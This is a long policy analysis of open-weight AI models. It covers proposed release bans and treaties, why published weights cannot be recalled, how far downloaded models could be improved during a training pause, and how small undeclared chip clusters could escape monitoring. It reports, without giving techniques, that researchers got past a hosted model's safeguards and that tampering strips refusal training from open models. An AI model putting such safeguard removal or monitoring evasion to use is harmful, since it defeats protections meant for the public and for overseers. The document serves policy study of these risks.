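The ban fits with Plan A's aim of keeping progress reversible, which *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes as one of the plan's four principles. If the deal collapsed, each side could destroy the computing capacity the other had built since signing, but neither could destroy every copy of a published model. Buteau points out in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* that the plan assumes the most dangerous progress depends on large data centres and scarce chips. A powerful published model that ran on modest hardware would weaken that assumption.

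One of Plan A's authors nevertheless told the critic that the plan would still work without the ban. When another commenter predicted that terrorists would then engineer pandemics, an author agreed that this would probably happen eventually, but suggested that better defences in the early 2030s might prevent the worst. These were quick replies in a comment thread and did not revise the plan, but they suggest that its authors want the ban mainly to prevent misuse and rely on monitored chips to enforce the slowdown. On that view, a slowdown is possible even with open weights, though they would be dangerous.

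### Tiered release and mandatory testing

Two milder designs regulate the release of models but not their training. In the first, which Özcan and colleagues recommend, developers may release a model more openly only after showing that it is safe. A developer might begin by offering the model only through its own servers, then let customers fine-tune it there, then give the weights to vetted researchers, and finally publish them. The developer gives up some control at each step, but only the last is certain to be irreversible. Giving weights to vetted researchers is also risky, since Meta's LLaMA leaked within a week of being shared this way.

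A tiered system needs a rule for moving between tiers, and the Centre for Future Generations wants standards with clear thresholds for open release. It also wants safeguards that survive tampering and a society better prepared for misuse. The safeguards it mentions include machine unlearning, which selectively erases dangerous knowledge from a model before release. The Centre warns that a single major misuse could turn the public against open models altogether, so supporters of open models have their own reasons to want thresholds.

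The US government considered a version of this in 2024. NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications, recommended that officials collect evidence on open-weight models and compare it with set thresholds before deciding whether to change policy. It wanted them to track, among other things, the gap between open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 Epoch AI estimate that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. If a closed model shows a dangerous ability first, regulators have roughly that long to decide whether anyone should publish a model with the same ability, and they have less time as the gap shrinks.

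The second design is mandatory testing of both open and closed models. Amodei has proposed that government agencies or licensed organisations test every frontier model, and that the government be able to block both commercial releases and internal use by developers. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports this on behalf of the AI Futures Project. He doubts that officials can avoid contested judgement calls, because risk assessment is so immature, but he prefers those calls to letting companies judge their own products.

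The same test matters more for an open-weight model, because the developer cannot correct a mistake after release. Testers would therefore have to fine-tune the model and remove its safeguards, as users will, before measuring what it can do. A pass mark strict enough for a hosted model could be far too lenient for an open-weight one.

| Proposal | Threshold | Rule on new releases | Rule on existing weights | Enforcement |
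|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, for MIRI | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for training, 10<sup>23</sup> for post-training, monitoring above 10<sup>22</sup> | None | Use allowed, large post-training runs banned | Monitored chips, inspections, sanctions, force as a last resort |
| Miotti and Wasil's treaty | An agreed amount of compute | No main provision | No main provision | An agency still to be negotiated |
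| Conditional AI safety treaty | A compute threshold for oversight | Audits of models and security | No main provision | AI safety institutes that can pause development |
| *A Narrow Path* | Compute thresholds for licences | Possible through licence conditions | No main provision | Regulators and an international body |
| PauseAI's proposal | Systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Deployment only after tests find no dangerous capabilities | No main provision | An international agency |
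| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Capabilities too dangerous to spread | Secure the weights of such models | No main provision | Security for chips and weights, threats of sabotage |
| AI Futures Project, Plan A | Limits that governments agree jointly | Advanced open-weight models banned | Ban covers only further models | Open research, monitored chips, mutual power to destroy them |
| Tiered release | Demonstrated safety | Access widens with the evidence | Cannot be withdrawn | Standards or release rules |
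| Mandatory testing | Frontier models, open and closed | Allowed after passing | Cannot be withdrawn | Governments block models that fail |

### Objections to release bans

The most common objection to a ban on releasing weights is that it would deprive the public of models to study and build on. A letter posted by Microsoft (2026) argues that open weights let universities, public institutions and start-ups use advanced models without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task. Researchers also need a model's weights to study its internal workings.

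The drafters offer researchers different compensation. Under the MIRI agreement, researchers could keep working with every model already published, and the Technical Body could exempt safety evaluations from the training limits. MIRI compares the 16-chip limit to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory, so most academic groups could continue without inspectors. But the agreement's research restrictions would harm science far more than a release ban would. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and defend it only as necessary. Plan A would be better for outside researchers, provided that they could use their right to run experiments on the newest models in practice.

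A second complaint is that bans protect the leading companies, because if nobody can download a strong model, everyone has to rent one. Plan A answers that public research would let dozens of companies catch up. It predicts that the leading AI companies will oppose the plan for that reason. Scher and colleagues argue that the present race is what concentrates power, since it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. Both replies answer the charge of favouring incumbents better than they answer the worry about governments. A commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that states could adopt Plan A's monitoring and quietly drop the parts that limit their own power.

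Privacy is the main example. The LessWrong critic objects that Plan A would route nearly all AI use through computers that governments can inspect. As the critic reads it, the plan would let at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide serve customers with a guarantee that nobody stores their data, while up to 100 billion could operate without that guarantee. With open weights, a medium-sized company can keep its data private by running a model on servers it controls.

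Defenders replied that few people run models privately today and providers in several countries could compete on privacy. The critic compared open weights to strong encryption, which protects people who do not use it by making those who do less conspicuous. A Plan A author offered to accept much more private inference as well as open weights. That would meet much of the objection but would make misuse harder to detect.

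Free expression raises a legal problem that the drafters have not solved. Scher and colleagues point to the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone creates it, even outside government. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the secrecy rule violates the First Amendment. The United States also restricted the export of encryption software as a munition until 1996.

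Governments restricted technical information in these cases, but a court might not let them do it again. The Supreme Court has not decided whether publishing model weights is protected speech. That question largely does not arise for the MIRI draft, which does not restrict weights, but the draft's ban on publishing research directly raises a constitutional problem because a scientific paper is plainly speech.

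Critics also doubt that anyone can set a workable threshold. Compute is a poor measure of danger, and a capability threshold requires tests that people trust. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training. They chose compute as a proxy, set the thresholds low, and would let the head of the Technical Body change them for 30 days in an emergency.

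A release rule avoids part of this problem because the model already exists and testers can examine it. They still cannot anticipate everything users will find later. Scher and colleagues mention that a new way of prompting could make an old model much better at some dangerous task. The developer could then restrict access to a closed model, but not to one whose weights it has released.

Others accept that a ban may eventually be necessary but object to the timing. Astral Codex Ten doubts that open-weight AI is sustainable in the long run, but would rather wait for that to become clear than use political capital on a ban now. The blog argues that because closed models are about six months ahead, there would be time to prepare for a dangerous open-weight model. This depends on governments being able to act within six months, and the mild declarations they produced in autumn 2026 give little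 reason to expect that. If such a model is released before they are ready, the release can't be undone.

### When the limits would end

The MIRI agreement has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting its restrictions: years of demonstrated success in making AI systems reliably pursue intended goals, expert consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. Governments might add their own conditions, for example on unemployment.

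The third condition, strong controls on proliferation, would be hard to reconcile with unrestricted publication of frontier models, so developers might regain permission to train such models long before they could publish them. The draft does not specify who would certify that the conditions had been met. The United States and China would both have to agree to any amendment, so either could keep the limits in place. In the version on the book's website, a 15-member council can change the technical thresholds by majority vote, which makes them easier both to tighten and to relax.

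A country that wants to leave the MIRI agreement must give 12 months' notice. During that year it must hand over or disable its covered chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Any weights it had downloaded would stay on its drives, so the remaining members would rely on its lack of chips to keep it from using or improving the largest models.

*A Narrow Path* sets a 20-year period, and Plan A's scenario reaches superintelligence around 2040 after a gradual, jointly supervised increase in capabilities. Lifland instead wants to prevent existentially dangerous AI until people know with high confidence how to build it safely, which he does not expect within a year or two. A fixed date is easier to negotiate, but it could arrive before the safety problem is solved.

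Tiered release and mandatory testing have no single end date, because regulators can relax them model by model. They could allow publication of a model with a certain biological capability once better vaccines and screening had sufficiently reduced the threat. Regulators would need to be more careful when allowing publication than when raising a compute cap. If a higher cap proves dangerous, governments can lower it again and stop the next training run, but they can't remove a published model from every computer that holds a copy.

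## Why published weights cannot be withdrawn

### Where the copies go

A release usually starts with one set of files on Hugging Face. At one gigabit per second, the 56 gigabytes of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B download in under eight minutes, and the 765 gigabytes of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash download in less than two hours.

Some of the people who download a model keep it for others to use. UMass Unity's *DeepSeek* page shows that a research computing cluster in Massachusetts stored R1 and 15 other DeepSeek models on February 10, 2025, three weeks after R1 came out. If DeepSeek deleted R1, researchers there could still use the cluster's copy. Hosting companies also keep copies so they can sell access. Alibaba distributes models through its own platform, ModelScope, so an American order for Hugging Face to remove models would leave a Chinese source in place.

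Peer-to-peer sharing needs no host. Pirate Face, a website that mirrors open models, offers them as torrents, which let users download pieces of a file from one another's computers. Each file comes with a checksum, a short code computed from its contents, so a downloader can confirm that nobody has altered it. The site lists more than 669,000 eligible models, but few people are sharing them so far. It shows 7.3 million downloads for Qwen3.8-27B but only seven computers offering the torrent, and only one offering DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The torrents also draw on Hugging Face while the files are still there, so it is not yet clear how well they would work after a takedown.

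Users also publish modified versions, or derivatives, under new names. Alibaba's Qwen family has more of these than any other model family. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) in August that Qwen had passed 3 billion downloads and 300,000 derivatives. According to TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*, Hugging Face counted 2.045 billion downloads this year and 151,448 derivatives. Alibaba's figures may be higher because they include other platforms, but Hugging Face's are safer to use. According to Hugging Face's report, which Constellation Research quotes, Qwen gains 180 to 210 derivatives a day.

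Neither number measures surviving copies. One person or automated program can download the same model many times, and many derivatives don't contain the model. In a Hugging Face dataset of 134,553 Qwen derivatives, 94,320 are classed as adapters, small add-on files that work only alongside the original weights. About 38,500 are fine-tuned or compressed versions, which usually do contain a full set of weights, and that is still far more than a developer could track down.

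Hugging Face (2026) reports that about half of the models it hosts have fewer than 200 downloads, while the top 200 account for almost half of all downloads. A developer might well succeed in withdrawing an obscure model, but the popular models are the ones that matter for a global limit.

### Microsoft's attempt to withdraw WizardLM-2

Microsoft researchers released the language model WizardLM-2 on April 15, 2024, and deleted it from Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub within hours. Android Authority reported that the team apologised on X for having "accidentally missed" a required test for toxic output. By then several people had downloaded the model and re-uploaded it to both sites, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. OctoAI, which ran models for customers, had put WizardLM-2 on its servers just before Microsoft withdrew it.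 OctoAI kept offering the model and ran its own toxicity test.

A few hours were more than enough time to download the larger WizardLM-2 model. It had about 141 billion weights, or 282 gigabytes at two bytes each, which take less than 40 minutes to download at one gigabit per second.

The case is mild because Microsoft had skipped a procedure and had not discovered a danger. If the company had found that the model could help someone build a weapon, the large hosting sites would probably have helped search for copies. But, as with Meta's takedown notices for LLaMA, their search would not have affected files that people kept on their own drives.

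### What Anthropic could take back in June 2026

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows how much more control a company keeps when it hosts a model instead of publishing its weights. Anthropic released both models on June 9. Amazon researchers then got past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an attack. Their report led to the export order of June 12. Anthropic also had to cut off customers who used the models through other companies. Amazon's cloud division told LBC that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions".

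According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company's repair was to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. The classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that the interruption lasted 18 days. When Fable 5 came back, every customer got the version with the new safeguard, and nobody could keep the old one.

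Anthropic also ran the test that had produced the attack code on other models, and all of them could write the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from Moonshot. The US government could make Anthropic change Fable 5 within weeks, but neither the government nor Moonshot could add a classifier to the copies of K2.7 that people already had.

Muhammad Amir, in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, takes the episode as evidence that halting one provider does not remove a capability that has already spread. This is right about the behaviour in Amazon's report, but less convincing about capabilities that only the suspended models had. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, and its customers could not use that ability for two weeks. If open-weight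 models trail by four to seven months in hacking, a suspension can keep a new hacking capability unavailable for about that long.

Exercising this control interrupts service for customers, including the organisations that were using Mythos 5 to defend their systems. A company that can't tolerate such an interruption has a good reason to run an open-weight model instead.

### How far "irreversible" goes

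*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes the International AI Safety Report's statement that there is no way to roll back all existing copies of a released model. This is true of any popular model. The effect of a release may still change over time, and governments may keep some influence over how people use the model.

Old models lose most of their appeal as better ones appear. Copies of WizardLM-2 presumably still exist, but someone planning a cyberattack in 2026 would have little reason to look for one. The largest models also need hardware that most individuals cannot afford.

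Licences still affect companies that obey the law. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the model for free, but a company that sells access to it must make a separate agreement with Moonshot if its group's revenue exceeds $20 million over 12 months. The licence has no clause that lets Moonshot recall the model. It requires users to follow applicable laws, so a company that continued a use of K3 after a government banned it would also breach the licence.

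Hosting sites can make a model harder to find. Hugging Face prohibits models designed to break into systems or generate malicious code. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in early October the site removed a version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, that its uploader had advertised for offensive hacking. Another version by the same uploader stayed up, as did similar models by others. In July the site held more than 6,500 models with labels indicating that their safeguards had been removed.

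Stricter hosting rules would deter casual users, who may not know where else to look. Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he distinguished this from distributing such models to everyone. Hosting rules in a treaty could therefore reduce the number of people misusing a model but would do little about a hostile state or a well-organised group.

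### What a pause would do to old weights

Old models would lose relative value more slowly during a pause. If a developer publishes a model that is six months behind the frontier, two years of ordinary progress would leave it two and a half years behind. After a two-year pause that everyone obeys, it would still be six months behind, so people would have more reason to keep and share copies. Running the model would also become cheaper unless the pause covered chips as well.

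Whether a pause in AI development makes the problem of published weights worse depends on the harm in question. A pause would preserve the commercial or military value of models that rivals had already downloaded, because competition depends on relative position. The risk from biological weapons depends on how much a model can help someone produce a virus. A pause would not make an old model any better at this, and it would prevent the release of newer models that would be better.

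A pause would also give defenders time. Software companies could use the best closed models to find and fix flaws that the published models can exploit, and attackers would not get a stronger model every few months. Biological defences take longer to build, so a short pause would help them less. Users might improve the published models during the pause, which would reduce the benefit in both cases.

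The timing of releases matters more if governments intend to pause AI development, because weights published just before a pause would stay close to the frontier until it ended. A long public negotiation could encourage developers to publish before the rules took effect. If governments instead ban publication without pausing development, closed models keep improving and the weights already in circulation fall behind.

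### Safeguards that users can remove

A downloaded copy comes without the classifiers and misuse monitoring that hosting companies add. Its only remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse dangerous requests, which users can undo.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models. For every model, at least one kind made it much more likely to answer harmful requests, with little loss of general ability. Five of the models had additional defences against tampering, but these largely failed. The models were all small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the study mainly measured how fully and convincingly they answered, not whether their answers would help a real criminal succeed.

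The harm from removing a model's safety restrictions depends on how capable the model is, so a weak model that complies with every request is much less worrying. Stokel-Walker cites Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In a separate test, the model complied with every harmful request once its safety restrictions were removed.

Before releasing a model's weights, a developer can assume the safeguards will fail and test how dangerous the model is without them. Before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned the model for malicious tasks and concluded that it was no more dangerous than existing models. The Centre for Future Generations objects that no outsider oversaw the decision and that this standard shifts as other models improve. Releases that each meet the standard can therefore still give the public steadily more dangerous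 models.

### Making a release safer in advance

A more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. A program first searched each document for suspicious terms. One version of the filter discarded every document with two or more of these terms, about 8% of the pre-training set. Another used a classifier to check some of the flagged documents and restore harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the training compute, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

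The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. By the usual approximation, that attack takes about 1.2 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, roughly 1/1,800 of the compute used to train the model. The experiment shows that filtering considerably increases the compute needed to restore the knowledge, but not what happens if an attacker uses 1% or 10% of the original training compute. Even an attack 100 times larger would fall below the 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP at which the MIRI draft begins to require reports.

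Despite the filter, the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Adding another defence helped, but none of the defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents. Filtering therefore protects most where the dangerous information is hard to find elsewhere.

Filtering also makes a model less useful to legitimate virologists. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method called GRAM, which adds a separate group of artificial neurons, or module, for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology, for example, the updates go mainly to the virology module. Deleting that module afterwards removes most of what the model learned about the subject. A developer could train the model once, keep the full version on its own servers,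 and publish a version without the sensitive modules.

In a test on a model with 800 million parameters, the method removed knowledge of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code nearly as well as filtering did, and it resisted malicious fine-tuning. When an "unlearning" technique was applied after training instead, fine-tuning restored most of the knowledge. Across models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the gap in performance between keeping a module and deleting it widened with size. But even after deletion, larger models were better at the removed subject than smaller ones, and frontier models are far larger than any of those tested.

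Amodei cited this research in Anthropic's July statement as a possible way to make open weights safer. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* is more cautious, saying that the company has not used the method in any Claude model and may never do so. The tests measured how well a model predicts text, not whether it can carry out a dangerous task. Some knowledge may also be too closely tied to general ability to separate. Cybersecurity is the obvious worry, because a model that is good at finding and fixing bugs already knows much of what an attacker needs.

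Claims of tamper resistance also need outside testing. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that developers often report that their defences resist thousands of fine-tuning steps, while independent testers break the best defences within several hundred. A second group, Roland and colleagues, found filtering robust in their experiments, though on smaller models.

Even if these methods work at full scale, they would help more with preventing misuse than with enforcing a pause. A developer can leave out virology and still publish a model that is excellent at programming. Someone who wanted to continue AI development during a pause would need the model's programming and mathematical abilities. Few developers would agree to remove those, because they are among the main reasons people download open-weight models.

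## How much released models could improve during a training pause

If every large training run stopped tomorrow and nobody cheated, people who had already downloaded a model could still improve it by fine-tuning it, applying reinforcement learning, training it on another released model's answers, letting it compute for longer on each question, or giving it better tools. They would start with capable models. In July 2026 the newsletter Interconnects compared each developer's best model and ranked Kimi K3 third, behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

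A pause would still prevent some improvements. Moonshot says that a new architecture and better training methods made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning compute into capability. Someone with only K2's weights cannot get most of that gain by fine-tuning, because a new architecture generally needs a new pre-training run.

### The 2023 estimates

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put many such methods on one scale. They asked how much more training compute a developer would have needed to get the same improvement without the method. If a model trained with C FLOP and given a calculator does as well as a plain model trained with C′ FLOP, then:

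compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" (Davidson et al., 2023) reviews published results on methods for improving models after their initial training, and includes no new experiments. Most of the methods improved benchmark performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute.

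| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | Over 67 on hard mathematics, about 5 on easier tests | About 10% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning a small model on a larger one's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% | Unchanged |
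| Generating 100 solutions and having a second model choose one | Over 26 on school mathematics | About 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| Agent software that searches through many attempts at a program | Over 10 on programming | None | About 80 times higher |

These figures should not be multiplied together, because most of the gains are narrow and Davidson and colleagues suspected that each added method would help less when several were applied to the same task. A ratio can also be large only because extra training compute barely improves results on that test. One early method for teaching models to follow instructions produced a gain above 3,900 on that skill but none on many other language tests.

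The estimates are also from 2023, and developers have since built many of these methods into the models they publish. In those estimates, asking a model to reason step by step gave a gain of more than a factor of 9. R1 already reasons this way without being asked, so its users cannot get the same gain again.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning needs examples of good answers and a modest amount of chip time. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured what AI agents could achieve with very little of both. Each agent had ten hours on one H100 chip to raise a small open-weight base model's score on a chosen test. The study used seven tests and four base models, which had 1.7 to 4 billion parameters and had been through pre-training only. Renting the chip cost at most about $30 per attempt.

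The base models averaged 7.5%, and the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised this to 23.2%. Much of the gain probably came from teaching the models to answer in the expected format, since the base models reached 18.1% when the prompt included a few worked examples. The developers' own post-trained versions, made with far more computing, averaged 51.1%.

Agents did best on narrow skills. One trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to turn requests into correctly formatted software commands 89% of the time, compared with 67% for Google's own version. However, Google was training a general assistant, while the agent only had to improve the model's score on one test.

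By November 2026 the best average on this test had risen to 39.0%, still with ten hours on one chip. *TrainExplorer* (2026) achieved this with agents that planned their experiments more systematically. Its models scored higher than the developers' versions on software commands (92% against 85%) but lower on the AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition (11.4% against 29.2%).

These experiments are weak evidence of how far someone could improve Kimi K3. The agents started with base models, so most of the improvements they made are ones a published model usually has already. During a pause, people would be trying to improve on the developers' versions, which the agents have not yet matched on most tests.

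### Reinforcement learning and its ceiling

Reinforcement learning needs problems with answers that a program can check, and enough computing for the model to attempt each one many times. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 chip-hours studying how the gains grow. They fitted this curve to the share of problems solved, R, after compute C:

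R = R<sub>0</sub> + (A − R<sub>0</sub>) / (1 + (C<sub>mid</sub> / C)<sup>B</sup>)

R<sub>0</sub> is the score at the start, and A is the ceiling. C<sub>mid</sub> is the compute needed to reach half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, reaching 75% of the gain takes three times C<sub>mid</sub> and reaching 90% takes nine times, so the last improvements need much more compute than the first.

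In the longest run, a model with 8 billion parameters trained for 100,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips, which are newer than the H100. A curve fitted to the first half of the run predicted the second half closely. The best recipe had a ceiling of about 61% on mathematics problems that the researchers had held back from training. A larger model had a higher ceiling.

Whether a ceiling exists is less certain. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that two curves fit the scores well, one that levels off and one that keeps rising. On the rising curve, each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, so improving a model on a few chips would still be slow.

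Better problems can also increase a model's gains from training. *Composition-RL* (2026) combined 12,000 existing mathematics problems into harder ones and used them to train Qwen3-4B-Base in stages. The second stage added 9.7 points on the 2024 AIME, and a third stage added an average of 2 points across all tests.

The limit on how much released models could improve during a pause depends largely on whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given many. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. The training seemed to help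 models find answers in fewer attempts, but only answers they could already find.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for a small Qwen model. The researchers picked 29 school-level problems that the model got right only after training, and the base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. But 2,000 further training steps raised accuracy from 30% to 41%, which the researchers considered a modest but real gain in reasoning.

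Other studies have found larger effects. *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) argues that a constraint commonly used to keep training stable also prevents a model from finding solutions its base version would not produce. Qwen-2.5 models trained with a method that allows wider exploration solved problems that their base versions had failed to solve.

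The most commercially relevant case comes from Cursor, which sells a code editor. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company trained Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters, further on code and then with large-scale reinforcement learning. The resulting model performed about as well as leading models on public programming tests. During the reinforcement learning, both its average score and its best score out of several attempts rose. The best score should not rise if training only makes a model quicker at finding answers it could already produce.

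*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) plausibly reconciles these findings. In its controlled experiments, reinforcement learning added abilities when pre-training had covered the task only thinly and the problems were just beyond what the model could do. Pre-training covers the material in standard mathematics tests heavily, which would explain the results of Yue and colleagues. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), reaches much the same conclusion.

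The base model therefore limits what reinforcement learning can do, though not strictly. Even if training only brought out abilities a released model already had, it could make the model far more useful for long tasks by making it more reliable. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 50 steps without an error about once in 200 tries. At 99% per step, it succeeds 61% of the time.

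### Distillation, longer inference and agent software

Yue and colleagues found that distillation can give a student model abilities it lacked. During a pause, people could use the strongest released models as teachers. Distillation takes little compute. Fine-tuning the small model in the 2023 table took about 1.9 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, a fifth of the MIRI draft's reporting threshold.

Davidson and colleagues pointed out that distillation cannot improve the strongest model, which has no better teacher. Interconnects notes that a student sometimes outperforms its teacher, so this limit isn't strict. Distillation would mostly bring smaller models closer to the best released one. This matters for enforcement because K3 needs a monitored cluster, and a small model that imitates it well might not.

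Longer inference means using more computing on each question, usually by making many attempts and choosing the best. In a 2022 experiment that Davidson and colleagues analysed, a model with 300 million parameters made a million attempts at each programming problem and beat a model thirty times its size that made a thousand. This works well in programming because tests can filter out bad answers. When it is hard to tell which of 100 answers is right, extra attempts soon stop helping.

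Repeated attempts at one question take little compute, though making them for millions of users would take a lot. R1 has 37 billion active parameters, so 100 attempts of 10,000 tokens each take about 7.4 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP. This is less than a millionth of the MIRI draft's post-training limit, and inference would not count towards that limit anyway.

Agent software lets a model run programs, search the web and keep track of a long task. Rank and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored about 20% at training other models when it used OpenAI's own software, but only 7.7% with a general-purpose alternative. Claude Opus 4.5 did equally well with either. In *TrainExplorer*, better software raised the score of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, from 31.7% to 39.0%, compared with 36.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model using OpenAI's software.

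Improving this software takes programmers and inference but no training of the agent itself, so a cap on training would not slow it. Nobody has shown where the gains stop. The MIRI draft is unclear about whether such work would be legal. Its definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes anything that leaves a model's parameters unchanged, such as prompting, but the commentary on its research ban includes improvements to inference.

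### What 16 chips could do in 73 days

The MIRI draft would let people keep up to 16 H100s without declaring them. At 8-bit precision an H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. Scher and colleagues assume that a training run achieves half of this, which gives 16 chips a combined speed of 1.58 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per second. The times follow by division:

- 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, where reporting begins, takes 7.3 days.
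- 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, the limit on post-training, takes 73 days, or about 28,000 chip-hours.
- 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the limit on new training, takes two years.

Hardware too small to be monitored could therefore reach the post-training limit in under three months. The owner would break the agreement by not reporting the run, but no inspector would be watching the chips. During a two-year pause, the same cluster could complete ten such runs.

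DeepSeek's experience gives an idea of how much 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP can improve a model. The company made an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base version of V3. Khatri and colleagues put the reinforcement learning at 100,000 hours on H800s, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, or 3.75% of the pre-training compute. If V3 took 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the reinforcement learning took about 1.2 × 10<sup>23</sup>, only just over the MIRI limit. DeepSeek reported that this training raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME from 15.6% to 71%.

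The limit looks too high on this evidence, because it would permit most of a run that turned a base model into a strong reasoning model. A second run of the same size on a model that has already had this training would probably achieve less, but how much less is unknown.

Slow training is one practical obstacle that makes the danger from small clusters less immediate. Scher and colleagues call their assumptions realistic but optimistic, and DeepSeek's chips averaged only about a third of the assumed rate during V3's pre-training. At that rate, 16 chips would need about 210 days to reach 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

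The second limit is memory. Ordinary training stores the weights plus corrections and running averages for every parameter, which commonly takes about 16 bytes per parameter in all. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, enough to fully train a model with about 80 billion parameters, far fewer than R1 has. Training a small adapter instead of the whole model needs much less memory, but K3 would still be too large. A model with 27 billion parameters fits easily, and 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP would be enough to train it on about 600 billion more tokens.

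Lowering the limit to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP would make more training runs illegal without making any of them easier to detect, since 16 chips would reach the new limit in a week. Allowing fewer undeclared chips would help more. Scher and colleagues mention 8 H100s as a possible revision, which would double the time needed to reach the original limit from 73 days to 146.

A lower FLOP limit would still be useful for companies that use declared clusters, because they own most of the chips and can train the largest models. Ordinary fine-tuning would remain far below the limit, although a company retraining a model as heavily as Cursor did might need an exemption. The draft sets its limit for each run, so governments would also have to add up successive runs on the same model. Otherwise, a developer might stop just short of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and continue training in a new run.

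### Whether restricting research is the real safeguard

All these calculations assume that training methods stay the same. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research partly because a single invention can make such an assumption false. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress. They worry especially about an invention that makes much better use of fine-tuning or inference, since it might arrive with little warning.

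Khatri and colleagues found that, in reinforcement learning, doing the calculations in a model's final layer at higher precision raised the estimated ceiling on performance from 52% to 61%. If the curve behind that estimate is right, no amount of extra computing with the old method would have reached 61%. A FLOP limit cannot prevent improvements of this kind, but a ban on research might.

But finding such improvements also takes chips. That study used 400,000 GB200-hours, which would take 16 H100s almost three years even if they were as fast as GB200s. A group with a small undeclared cluster would find it much easier to use published methods than to discover new ones.

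Many of those methods are already public. The agents in *TrainExplorer* choose their training strategies from a library of more than 300 research papers. When the researchers removed this planning stage, the score on one base model fell from 37.8% to 32.5%. Published papers, like released weights, cannot be recalled, so even under a research ban people could keep improving released models for some time by applying what is already known. Restricting research would therefore do little during a six-month pause, but it could determine whether a ten-year pause holds.

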